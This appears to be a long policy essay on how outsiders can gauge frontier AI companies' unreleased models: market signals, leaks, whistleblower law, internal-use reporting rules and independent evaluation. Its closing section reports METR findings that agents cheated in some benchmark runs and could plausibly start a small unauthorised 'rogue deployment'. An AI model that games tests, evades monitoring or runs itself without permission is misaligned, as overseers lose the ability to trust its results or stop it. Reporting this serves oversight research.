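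These explanations have little to do with what AI models could do. In November, while AI shares were falling, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for accelerated research and an unreleased version of Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone who took falling chip shares as a sign that AI was stalling would have been badly wrong.

An event study is supposed to remove this kind of noise by subtracting the market's return. But large AI companies now make up much of the Nasdaq. If Anthropic announced a discovery that raised the value of every AI company by 5%, subtracting the Nasdaq's return would remove much of that gain. Subtracting a broader index's return would remove less of the gain, but would leave in more of the effect of unrelated news about elections, interest rates and chip companies.

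Rising interest rates are just as ambiguous. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that they could mean investors have started to expect transformative AI. But rates could also rise because AI companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres, governments are borrowing more, or investors expect higher inflation. Comparing ordinary bonds with inflation-protected ones helps show whether expected inflation is the cause, but it doesn't help distinguish between the other explanations.

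Bitcoin looks like an easier case. The news site Bloomingbit reported that Bitcoin's price fell sharply on 5 December after Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography. The announcement was directly relevant because Bitcoin relies on cryptography to stop people from spending each other's money. It also came on a Saturday, when stock markets were closed and there was little other financial news.

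Even so, AI shares had dropped again on Friday, and some Bitcoin holders may have been selling risky assets in general. An event study would compare Bitcoin with other assets that trade at weekends, ideally including one digital currency with a different kind of cryptography. If Bitcoin fell much further than the others, the announcement would be the likely cause.

That would still show only what traders feared. The companies hadn't named the algorithms, so most traders knew no more about the models than anyone else who read the statement. An unexplained fall in the days before the announcement would be more informative, because some people at the companies and in the US government already knew about the discovery.

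## The case for relying on people: hiring, departures and whistleblowers

Anyone who knew about the weaknesses in cryptography before 5 December could have given the secret away without trading anything, by telling a journalist. Frontier AI companies employ thousands of people, some of whom leave for rivals or come to think that their employer is reckless. On this view, a major advance can't stay secret for long because too many people know about it.

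The strength of the argument depends on how many people know and how readily they talk. If each of N insiders independently has a probability p of revealing a secret in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does so is:

1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>

If each insider has a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing a secret in a given year, a secret shared by 3,000 insiders has a 95% chance of coming out within a year, but one shared by 50 has a 5% chance. In 2016 the physicist David Robert Grimes estimated the chance per insider at about four in a million, based on three secrets that had eventually come out, including mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. At that rate, even 3,000 insiders would probably keep a secret for decades. AI staff evidently talk much more readily, since Axios drew on more than two dozen people for its November 2026 story on unreleased models.

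A leak may also go to the wrong people. More than 100,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project, most without knowing what they were making, and the American public first heard of it after the bombing of Hiroshima. By then, a few of those who did know had been passing secrets to the Soviet Union for years.

### Job advertisements, profiles and visa filings

Outsiders can learn something even when employees say nothing, because companies advertise jobs publicly. These advertisements are most useful for revealing a new line of work. If an AI company that has only sold software advertises for people to run a biology laboratory, it is probably planning experiments. A run of advertisements for security engineers might mean the company expects to have a model worth stealing, but the company could also be reacting to a break-in.

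Profiles on sites such as LinkedIn show whom a company hired and where they worked before, so outsiders can estimate the size of a team. People update their profiles late, though, and someone on a secret project can leave the job description blank.

Visa filings are more reliable because the government can penalise employers for false statements. Before an American company hires a foreign specialist on an H-1B visa, it must file a form with the job title, workplace and wage. The Department of Labor publishes these details every quarter. But OpenAI and Anthropic call many of their researchers "member of technical staff", so the job title gives almost no information about their work. The number of filings can also change for unrelated reasons, such as the $100,000 fee that the US government introduced for many new applications in September 2025.

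Economists have used staffing data to measure investment in AI that doesn't appear in company accounts. In *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (2024), Tania Babina, Anastassia Fedyk and colleagues used résumés and job advertisements to estimate how many AI workers American firms employed. Firms that added more of them between 2010 and 2018 grew faster and introduced more new products. This is good evidence that staffing data can be informative about a large group of firms over eight years, but it doesn't show that anyone could use the data to rank three frontier developers this year.

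Moves between companies are harder to interpret. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, found in its 2025 report on tech talent that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI. They may have thought Anthropic's research was better, but they may also have preferred its culture or expected its shares to rise faster. Fortune (2026) reported in January that three members of the founding team of Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up run by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, were returning to OpenAI. They knew their start-up's research well, so their departure might be a bad sign for the company. But all three had worked at OpenAI before, and a better salary or more chips would explain the move just as well.

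People also treat departures from safety teams as evidence of what a company has built. When many of OpenAI's safety researchers left in 2024, their former colleague Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that he suspected they shared his belief that the company was "fairly close" to artificial general intelligence and not ready for it. He couldn't speak for all of them, and "fairly close" is too vague to check. Reorganisations are no clearer as evidence. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* counts the preparedness team as the third safety group that OpenAI has taken apart. These changes may show that the company's priorities have shifted, but they could happen whether its internal models were improving quickly or slowly.

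### Headcount when AI does the research

Staffing data become less useful as AI does more of the research. Kwon and Casper report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI wrote about 90% of the company's code. They also cite OpenAI's goals of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

Research effort is roughly the number of researchers multiplied by what each can do. Taken at face value, the fourfold gain that Anthropic reported from Mythos Preview would let 1,000 researchers do the work of 4,000, while job advertisements, profiles and visa filings still showed 1,000. A company might even cut its research staff because its models had become good enough to replace them, and outsiders could misread the cuts as a sign of trouble. Spending on computing would be a better proxy for research effort at such a company.

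Automation also leaves fewer people who could reveal a secret. If each insider has the same one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking in a given year, cutting insiders from 3,000 to 300 reduces the chance of a leak that year from 95% to 26%.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

A company can try to keep people quiet by contract. Confidentiality agreements forbid employees to share company information, and non-disparagement agreements also forbid criticism that reveals nothing secret. Until May 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement or lose equity they had already earned, according to The Information.

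*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign away his right to complain about OpenAI. The company backed down after press coverage. Before that, outsiders could not tell whether former employees who said nothing were content or had signed that right away.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that barred criticism about risks, to set up anonymous reporting channels, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed. Their main legal complaint was that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal activity, but much of what worried them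 was legal.

### Whistleblower law in late 2026

The California Legislature's *CA SB53*, a 2025 law on frontier AI developers, partly addresses that complaint by protecting some employees who report a danger even if nobody has broken a law. A similar federal bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would protect more people, but Congress has not passed it. The European Union relies on its general whistleblower directive, which has covered violations of the AI Act since 2 August 2026.

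| | California's SB 53 | Federal bill | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In a Senate committee since May 2025 | In force for the AI Act since August 2026 |
| Who is protected | Employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees, and contractors | Employees, contractors and suppliers |
| What they can report | A catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53's transparency rules | An AI security vulnerability or violation | A violation of the AI Act |
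| Whom they can tell | The Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with power to investigate | Congress, the Justice Department or their employer | Their employer, national authorities or the EU's AI Office |

SB 53 sets a high bar for danger. There must be a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also cause that harm by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

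Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that the law excludes contractors, outside auditors and most ordinary engineers. Luskin also finds it unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a "federal authority", and points out that the law doesn't mention back pay or damages. The threshold is a little easier to meet than it looks, because employees need only "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists. LawAI explains that an older state law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects other employees who report violations of law.

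If a covered employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and give each person who reports a concern monthly updates on what they are doing about it.

The federal bill would provide strong remedies, including reinstatement and double back pay. As of June 2026, it had not moved since its referral to committee in May 2025, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to strengthen and pass such protections.

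The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets people with a professional connection to a developer report anonymously to the AI Office and answer its follow-up questions. The office can now do more with a tip because it gained formal powers in August to investigate and enforce the rules for general-purpose models, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). But it has three months to report back, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. At its recent pace, OpenAI would release three new leading models in six months. AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, says that protection against retaliation depends on having a contract under EU law. A researcher in San Francisco could therefore use the tool but would probably not be protected from retaliation.

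Under these laws, information goes mostly to governments and managers. The EU directive protects people who go public only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act. California exempts reports from covered employees from public-records requests, but its Attorney General must publish an anonymised summary every year from 2027, without trade secrets.

Employees also may not be able to lawfully report a surprisingly capable model, because a model a year ahead of everything on sale may pose no catastrophic danger and break no rule. Company policies could be broader than the law. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) lists misleading regulators, evaluators or the public about AI capabilities among the concerns such a policy might cover. An employee still couldn't use that category if the company had said nothing about the model's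 capabilities.

### What insiders revealed in 2025 and 2026

Most of the insiders who spoke publicly in these two years revealed more about their employers' conduct than about unreleased models. In December 2025, Wired reported that the economist Tom Cunningham had left OpenAI after warning colleagues of a tension between rigorous research and advocacy for the company. His warning was a reason to read OpenAI's economic research more sceptically. The following month, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had objected to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies.

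In February 2026, *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that researchers responsible for safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly left within the same week. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that his employer and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" (Pfeiffer and Huo, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns amid AI safety concerns*). Important staff still at Anthropic then endorsed the view that AI companies might be racing towards catastrophe (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Their endorsements were the most informative part of the episode, because they still had access to the company's internal work and had more to lose by speaking. Soon afterwards David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and argued that AI companies should operate like nuclear plants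 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak. The company said they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). But the researchers told Huo that OpenAI had punished them for being outspoken about safety (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

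*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece Koch wrote with two co-authors, gives more of the researchers' side. Korbak had been a point of contact for one of the independent evaluators investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Wang said she had opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes. Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he "was speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Koch runs AIWI and advocates for whistleblowers, so the account is not neutral. Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because they haven't seen the information that OpenAI says the three mishandled.

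SB 53 might not have helped even if Balesni's account is right. As safety researchers, the three may well have been covered employees, but the law doesn't protect disclosures to independent evaluators.

Outsiders sometimes reveal AI companies' safety incidents before the companies do. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) therefore goes slightly too far in taking the firings as a sign that, for now, the companies alone decide what the public learns about these incidents. By Koch's account, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in only after Hugging Face had announced it, and outside investigators found at least one other incident before OpenAI said anything. People harmed by a model can also report what happened, and they haven't signed the company's confidentiality agreements.

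### Partial knowledge, motives and proof

An employee may be honest and still wrong about the company as a whole. Someone who tests a model for cyberattacks may not know how well it does research, and an engineer who sees one impressive result may not know that it took a thousand attempts.

Insiders' motives can also distort what they disclose. Employees who own shares gain if people believe their company is ahead, and employees who fear AI may dwell on the most alarming results, so both groups have reasons to make an unreleased model sound strong. Managers who would rather play it down, perhaps to avoid regulation, have less reason to call a journalist. Leaks are therefore likely to exaggerate capability somewhat, though companies could still have advances that nobody leaks.

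Whistleblowers would find it hard to prove their claims because the best evidence is the model itself, and copying its weights would be a serious theft. A test score is easier to pass on, but it is also easier to invent, and the company can dismiss it without publishing the correct figure.

Many people with useful information never share it because they may lose their job, be sued over a confidentiality agreement, or forfeit unvested shares. Those with security clearances could lose them, and the penalties are much heavier if the information is classified. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) cites research finding that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That doesn't prove that internal reporting is riskier, since most employees probably tell a manager first.

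OpenAI's whistleblowing policy is the most detailed that a frontier company has published, according to AIWI. In January 2026 it grew from three pages to 13, adding a separate category for AI safety concerns and a promise to acknowledge reports within two business days. But AIWI found no binding language that makes the policy's promises against retaliation enforceable beyond what the law requires. At that time, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published a whistleblowing policy.

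### Corroboration and legal advice

Journalists can reduce these problems by finding several sources. Suppose an outsider gives a rumoured advance a 20% chance of being real, and each source is three times as likely to report it if it is real than if it is not. Three independent sources would multiply the odds by 27, from 1:4 to 27:4, raising the probability to about 87%. If all three heard the rumour from the same colleague, they would count as one source, and the probability would be only 43%. Anonymity makes people more willing to talk, but it also prevents readers from checking whether the sources are independent, so they have to trust that the journalist asked.

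Specialist services make it less risky for employees to speak up. AIWI connects employees with lawyers, some of whom work for free. It also runs Third Opinion, a service that lets employees anonymously ask independent experts about a concern without revealing confidential information. An employee who has seen one worrying test result can use it to find out whether the result matters before risking their career by reporting it.

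A lawyer may also find protection that the employee didn't know about. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act lets people disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. Because Anthropic is now listed on the stock market, employees who believe it has misled investors about its internal models can also report it to the Securities and Exchange Commission. AIWI warns that they must do so to qualify for protection under the Dodd-Frank Act, because the Supreme Court has ruled that an internal report isn't enough.

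### What no physical measurement can reveal

An insider can answer questions that outsiders can't answer from satellite images and electricity bills. Outsiders know the size of Colossus 2 but not how much of it Anthropic uses, and an engineer who schedules Anthropic's training runs could tell them. Insiders may also know that an undisclosed model exists, whether its gains came from more computing power or a new idea, and whether the company plans to release it.

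Insiders can even reveal when a company was secretly ahead, as an Anthropic employee did by disclosing the company's early equivalent of ChatGPT. Comparing two companies' internal models is much harder, because hardly anyone has used both. A researcher who had just moved from one company to the other would be best placed to do it, but their knowledge of the old employer's models would be out of date within months, and their confidentiality agreement would probably last longer than that.

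## The case for laws that require reports on internal use

Researchers who talk about an unreleased model take a personal risk to answer questions that their employer could answer quickly. Supporters of reporting laws think the employer should have to answer them. Outsiders can infer some of what a company has built from chips, share prices and leaks, but the company can usually explain away any one clue. A law could require every large developer to answer the same questions on the same dates, with penalties for false answers. A regulator could then compare the companies' internal models, which almost no insider can do.

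### The 2023 reporting order

The United States had a rule of this kind for little more than a year. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents some control over industry for national security. The order applied to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" powerful general-purpose models, which at first meant models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. These companies had to tell the federal government about current and planned training, how they protected model weights, and how their models performed in safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

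Keeping a model internal didn't exempt a company from the order, because the duty to report began with training rather than release. But the reports went to officials, not to the public. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished a rule that would have made the reports quarterly.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026, traces the high compute thresholds in American state bills back to the threshold in the order, which is no longer in force. On the assumptions used earlier for Colossus 2, a training run there would reach that threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in only about a day and a half.

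### The rules now in force or about to be

Three sets of rules have wording that could cover a model that never leaves the company.

| | Trigger words | Regular reporting on internal use | Deadline for reporting incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | "internal use of its frontier models" | Confidential summary every three months | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
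| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | "internal use of its frontier models" | Confidential summary every three months | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent risks |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | "putting into service" a system "for own use" | Mainly a high-level description of the company's safety process | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

### What California learns

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets separate reporting rules for release and internal use. A developer must publish a report on a new model when it makes the model available to a third party. For internal use, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" that such use creates. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer gives the office in writing. The developer must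 also publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses internal use, so it can't avoid reporting simply by never assessing the risk.

If Anthropic assessed the risks of its staff's heavy use of Model 2, California may well have received a summary of that assessment before the public heard of the model in August 2026. But SB 53 doesn't require the summary to name a model, give a test score or compare the model with anything on sale, so an official could have read it without realising that Anthropic had a stronger model than the ones it sold.

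The public learns even less, because the internal-use summaries are exempt from public-records requests and the office must restrict them to staff who need to see them. SB 53 lets the office pass incident reports to the governor, the state legislature and the federal government, but the clause doesn't mention the summaries. Starting in January 2027, the office must publish anonymised totals every year, but only for critical safety incidents. Nothing in the law requires the summaries to be made public, though a company could publish its own.

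An earlier version of the bill would have made much more information public. In July 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the bill would force companies to publish risk assessments of their internal models, which no major developer was then doing. By September, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), amendments meant to reduce opposition had made those assessments confidential and removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. They had also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. Anthropic, which supported the bill, spends $1 million on compute and infrastructure about every 13 minutes at its third-quarter rate.

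The law also requires summaries only from developers whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Safe Superintelligence sells nothing, so it could train a model far above the compute threshold without having to tell California how its staff use it.

The company would still have to report critical safety incidents, but SB 53 defines these narrowly. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign government stole the best unreleased model in the world and no one died or was injured as a result, the law would not require the company to report the theft.

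### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same provisions on internal use, according to Kwon and Casper. Its main addition is a register of large developers, who must file a statement with the state's financial regulator before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and renew it every two years. The regulator will know which companies to question, though not which models they have. The act covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, so a company that trained a model elsewhere and kept it away from its New York staff might argue that the act doesn't apply.

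Illinois has gone further than California and New York in checking what companies say. According to CSIS, its SB 315 requires outside audits, which the final versions of the other two states' laws leave optional. The three laws are otherwise similar in structure. SB 315 takes effect in January 2027, and the audits start in 2028. How much it reveals about unreleased models will depend on what the auditors have to examine. If they check only whether a company followed its own safety framework, they will examine internal models only where the framework covers them, and they may never measure what a model can do.

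### Internal use under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act may cover internal models, depending on how several of its clauses are read together. The duties for general-purpose models begin when a company places a model on the market. But the Act also applies to AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use. A recital (a passage in the preamble that guides interpretation) treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into such a system. Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act covers most internal models, because staff normally use them with tools and access to the company's computers.

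That conclusion looks too confident, because the same recital exempts a developer's own model when the company uses it for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A company could argue that its research model fits this description, and a regulator could reply that the research is essential to the next product. The Act's definition also refers to own use in the EU, so it may not cover a model that only staff in San Francisco use.

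A separate exemption for systems that exist for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development is less likely to help the companies. Kwon and Casper argue that using AI to speed up the development of commercial models doesn't qualify.

Developers can sign the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. The code requires signatories to assess serious risks throughout a model's life. The most useful document under the code is the Model Report, which contains detailed test results. It must also describe how the company has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, as Charnock and colleagues point out. But the report is due only when the model goes on the market. If a model never goes on the market, the EU's AI Office mostly receives the company's general safety framework and reports of serious incidents.

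The incident rules have produced at least one report. OpenAI told the AI Office about the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which began during an internal test, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. But that break-in had an outside victim that could also report it, so the case doesn't show what the office would hear about an incident that no outsider had noticed.

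### Attempts to override the states

Congress could replace the state laws before they have produced much information, since SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. In 2025 Congress considered but dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. That December, according to CSIS, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge such laws in court.

Two proposals followed in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a bill drafted by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI suggested writing the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then barring states from adding their own. OpenAI's proposal could make the internal-use summaries a national requirement if Congress copied that part of the state laws.

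*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted to override state laws and give the federal government power to block unsafe releases. That power might reveal little about internal models, because it would apply only when a company tried to release a model.

Supporters of the state laws disagree about whether they are enough. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) says that "mere transparency is insufficient". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published a year after SB 53 passed, still defends the approach as a way to gather evidence for later policy.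 It adds that California needs better ways to evaluate models, enough information about serious incidents, and a plan for AI that fully automates AI research. All three affect whether the state could understand what a company reported.

### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper find three gaps in these laws, which they trace to the assumption, borrowed from product regulation, that a company finishes a product and then puts it on the market.

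One problem is unclear scope. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require a developer's framework to explain how it reviews risks before deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally", but neither defines "extensively". It could refer to the number of users, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the results. This matters less for SB 53's quarterly summaries, because that clause refers only to "internal use".

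Assessing models on fixed dates leaves another gap, because they can change between assessments. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then spends February training it on internal code and connecting it to new tools. By March the model may be able to do much more, even though each change looked too small to report. By the time the quarterly summary is due, it may describe a model that has already changed again. The EU code tries to solve this by requiring a new assessment after a material change, but the company decides what is material.

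The most serious obstacle to measuring capability is that regulators don't know what to ask for. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from 2025, would let the Energy Department demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, far more than California can get. But officials would first have to know that the bill covered the developer, and its ban on deployment without evaluation applies only when a model leaves "the custody of the developer". A company could therefore use a powerful model internally for years before anyone thought to ask about it.

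Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on what a model does, such as important work the company relies on, regardless of what the company calls it. Another option is to require a report once a company has used a set amount of total compute to run a model. This threshold would be harder to evade, but it could cover a harmless model that answers millions of simple questions and miss a dangerous one that runs rarely.

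### What the reports should contain

A law that reached every internal model would still need to specify what companies must say. Charnock and colleagues propose questions about four subjects:

- **Capabilities:** how internal models relate to public ones, how they score on a few benchmarks, and what share of the computing for internal AI use goes to them.
- **Use:** which tasks they do, how long they work without human guidance, and how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
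- **Safeguards:** how the company monitors the models, and whether it has tested if they can evade monitoring.
- **Governance:** who can use the models, for what, and how the company responds to worrying behaviour.

The computing share could be especially revealing. If staff sent 10% of their AI work to unreleased models in one quarter and 70% in the next, outsiders would have good reason to think that a much more useful model had arrived, even without knowing its name or scores. The question needs careful wording, though. Charnock and colleagues count a model as internally deployed if it does important research or engineering inside the company, even if customers can use it too. Under that definition, a company could report a high share without having any unreleased models.

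For companies that can't answer everything, Charnock and colleagues pick four priorities. One is how internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models, which is in effect the hidden lead. The others are monitoring, safeguards and human review. They omit the computing share, perhaps because it is commercially sensitive.

Charnock and colleagues answer the trade-secret objection by proposing different amounts of detail for different readers. The public would get a general summary, redacted where necessary, while regulators and trusted evaluators would see more under confidentiality agreements. A company could report its exact chip use to a regulator and publish only a rough measure of how it had changed. It could also tell regulators at once which internal models are versions of public ones, and tell the public after a short delay. They argue that much of this would only slightly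 extend what companies already disclose. That is fair for broad descriptions of use, but the figures most useful for measuring a company's lead are often the ones its rivals most want.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, concentrate on how far AI has taken over AI research. They propose 14 metrics and think four of them are promising for confidential reporting to governments:

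- how much the company uses AI in high-stakes decisions
- how often AI systems subvert the research process
- how the company distributes its compute
- what share of its research spending goes to capital, such as computers, rather than to staff

A company that spends $2 billion on researchers and $6 billion on computing has a capital share of 75%. If it triples its computing budget to run AI researchers and hires nobody, its capital share rises to 90%. One very large training run could have the same effect, so Chan and colleagues recommend reading several metrics together. If the company also used a larger share of its compute to run models, automation would be the more likely explanation.

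Chan and colleagues also suggest that governments could collect the figures as totals for the whole industry. This would protect individual companies but remove the information needed to measure concentration. If four companies each doubled their automated research, the total could be the same as if one had increased its research fivefold and the others had not changed. With so few companies at the frontier, the totals might not protect them well, because each could subtract its own figure and learn something about its rivals.

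*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) objects that nobody has said what values of such metrics should prompt action. A regulator who learns that AI makes 60% of a company's research decisions still doesn't know whether to intervene. That is a serious problem for safety rules but less so for measurement, because outsiders could learn a lot from seeing the figure rise from 20% to 60% in a year, even without an agreed limit.

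### The America First Policy Institute's proposals

The America First Policy Institute, an ally of the administration that revoked the 2023 order, has also demanded reporting. In July 2026 its *Under the Radar* argued that federal policy had an "undisclosed-models loophole". The voluntary review under Executive Order 14409 applies only to models that a company plans to share. The order also mentions working with developers to identify powerful models still under development, but the institute thinks it is unclear whether this gives the government access to them.

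Export controls had the same weakness. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department stopped Anthropic from giving foreigners, including its own foreign staff, access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to a reportedly leaked copy of the department's letter, the ban named those two models but not their successors. The institute cites reports that a successor finished training later that month without any controls. Foreign employees who lost access to the named models could therefore still have used a better one.

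The institute worries that foreign spies could steal undisclosed models or that employees could misuse them, leaving the government to defend against capabilities it had never seen. It offers three options:

1. Officials could interpret the existing voluntary review to include undisclosed models.
2. The president could require leading companies to give agencies access as soon as a model matches or exceeds the company's previous best on the government's classified tests.
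3. Companies could report regularly, perhaps every month, on their best undisclosed models. The reports would include benchmark scores and the computing power devoted to using the models.

The government would learn far more about capability from monthly reports with scores than from California's summaries. Comparing each model with the company's previous best is a sensible way to trigger a report, because it applies "no matter the stage of development" and doesn't depend on what the company calls the model. But someone has to test models often enough to notice when one reaches the reporting threshold. A compulsory version would also need a legal basis, as the 2023 order had in the Defense Production Act. All three options would inform the government rather than the public.

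### Cost, leaks, racing and self-reporting

Opponents of SB 53 included the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, an industry group. Cost is a weak objection to requiring written reports from companies this large. Charnock and colleagues don't estimate the cost, but they expect most of the work to come at the start, when a company lists its internal models and decides who will report on them. Repeated testing could be more expensive, because realistic research tasks take a lot of computing and are hard to run reliably.

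Leaks are a more serious worry. A file comparing every company's best unreleased models would be very valuable to a foreign intelligence service or a competitor. California reduces the risk by asking only for summaries and restricting who can read them, but this also limits what the state can learn. More detailed reports would be more useful, but they would also be a more attractive target for theft, and the risk would grow with each additional agency given a copy.

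Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that reports could also make companies race to automate their research, and they would keep figures on computing power confidential if a rough summary gave away too much. Confidentiality largely answers the objection to reporting to a regulator, but it would deny the public one of the best indicators of what companies are doing internally.

A duty to report can discourage companies from looking for problems. If a worrying test result must go into the next report, managers may prefer not to run the test. Keeping reports confidential reduces embarrassment, but a company could still fear that the regulator would act on them.

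The hardest problem is that companies write the reports themselves. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. Charnock and colleagues think companies have little incentive to mislead, because investigators could later use the written record against them. That risk probably discourages outright lies more than careful omissions, and a $1 million penalty adds little deterrence. Kwon and Casper point out that neither California nor New York has an independent way to verify the summaries.

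A regulator could check a company's reported computing power against its electricity use, its rental contracts and, in Anthropic's case, its audited accounts. A reported benchmark score would be harder to check, because an outsider would have to run the model.

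## The case for independent evaluators inside the companies

Some outsiders have already run unreleased models. Supporters of independent evaluation think running a model is the only reliable way to find out what it can do, because every other method relies on a proxy or on the company's own account. An evaluator inside the company can give the model new tasks, read the reasoning behind its answers and ask engineers about odd results. The evaluator can then publish conclusions without revealing how the company built the model.

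METR has done much of this work. It is funded mainly by donations and, according to METR, has not accepted funding from AI companies or donations from frontier companies' employees. It uses the companies' models free of charge.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's broadest study is its Frontier Risk Report, which covers 16 February to 16 March 2026. Its subject was whether AI agents working inside the companies could start running on their own without permission, which METR calls a "rogue deployment". To answer that, METR first had to find out how capable the agents were. METR describes the process as follows:

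1. Four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) let METR use the strongest models they had in house. They also supplied private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.
2. METR tested the models and wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its private information METR could make public. Until it had approved any, it could leave the project without anyone announcing that it had taken part.
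4. METR wrote one public report on all four companies and sent them a draft a week before publication. They could comment on the draft but had no right to block it.

METR said it had noted every redaction important to its conclusions. METR itself decided which redactions were important, and it acknowledged that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

Participants' right to leave quietly also makes the participant list harder to interpret. SpaceXAI, which owns the chips at Colossus 2, isn't on it. The public can't tell whether METR never asked the company, the company refused, or it joined and then left.

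### What METR learned from its access

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that AI agents were already doing significant engineering work at the companies. When results were easy to check, as in finding software vulnerabilities or making code run faster, agents completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at tasks that required strategic judgement or anticipating an opponent.

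METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. In one benchmark, MirrorCode, an agent has to recreate a complex program in another programming language without seeing the original code. METR found that agents had cheated in some apparently successful runs on long tasks, so anyone who saw only the scores would have overrated the agents.

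Outsiders could have learned some of this from public models. The access mattered most for setting an upper limit on what the models could do. When an unreleased model produces a proof or a break-in, outsiders learn only that it can do at least that much. With access, METR could say what the best internal models at four companies probably couldn't do. It concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one going if the company made a serious effort to stop it. METR said it could state this limit without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

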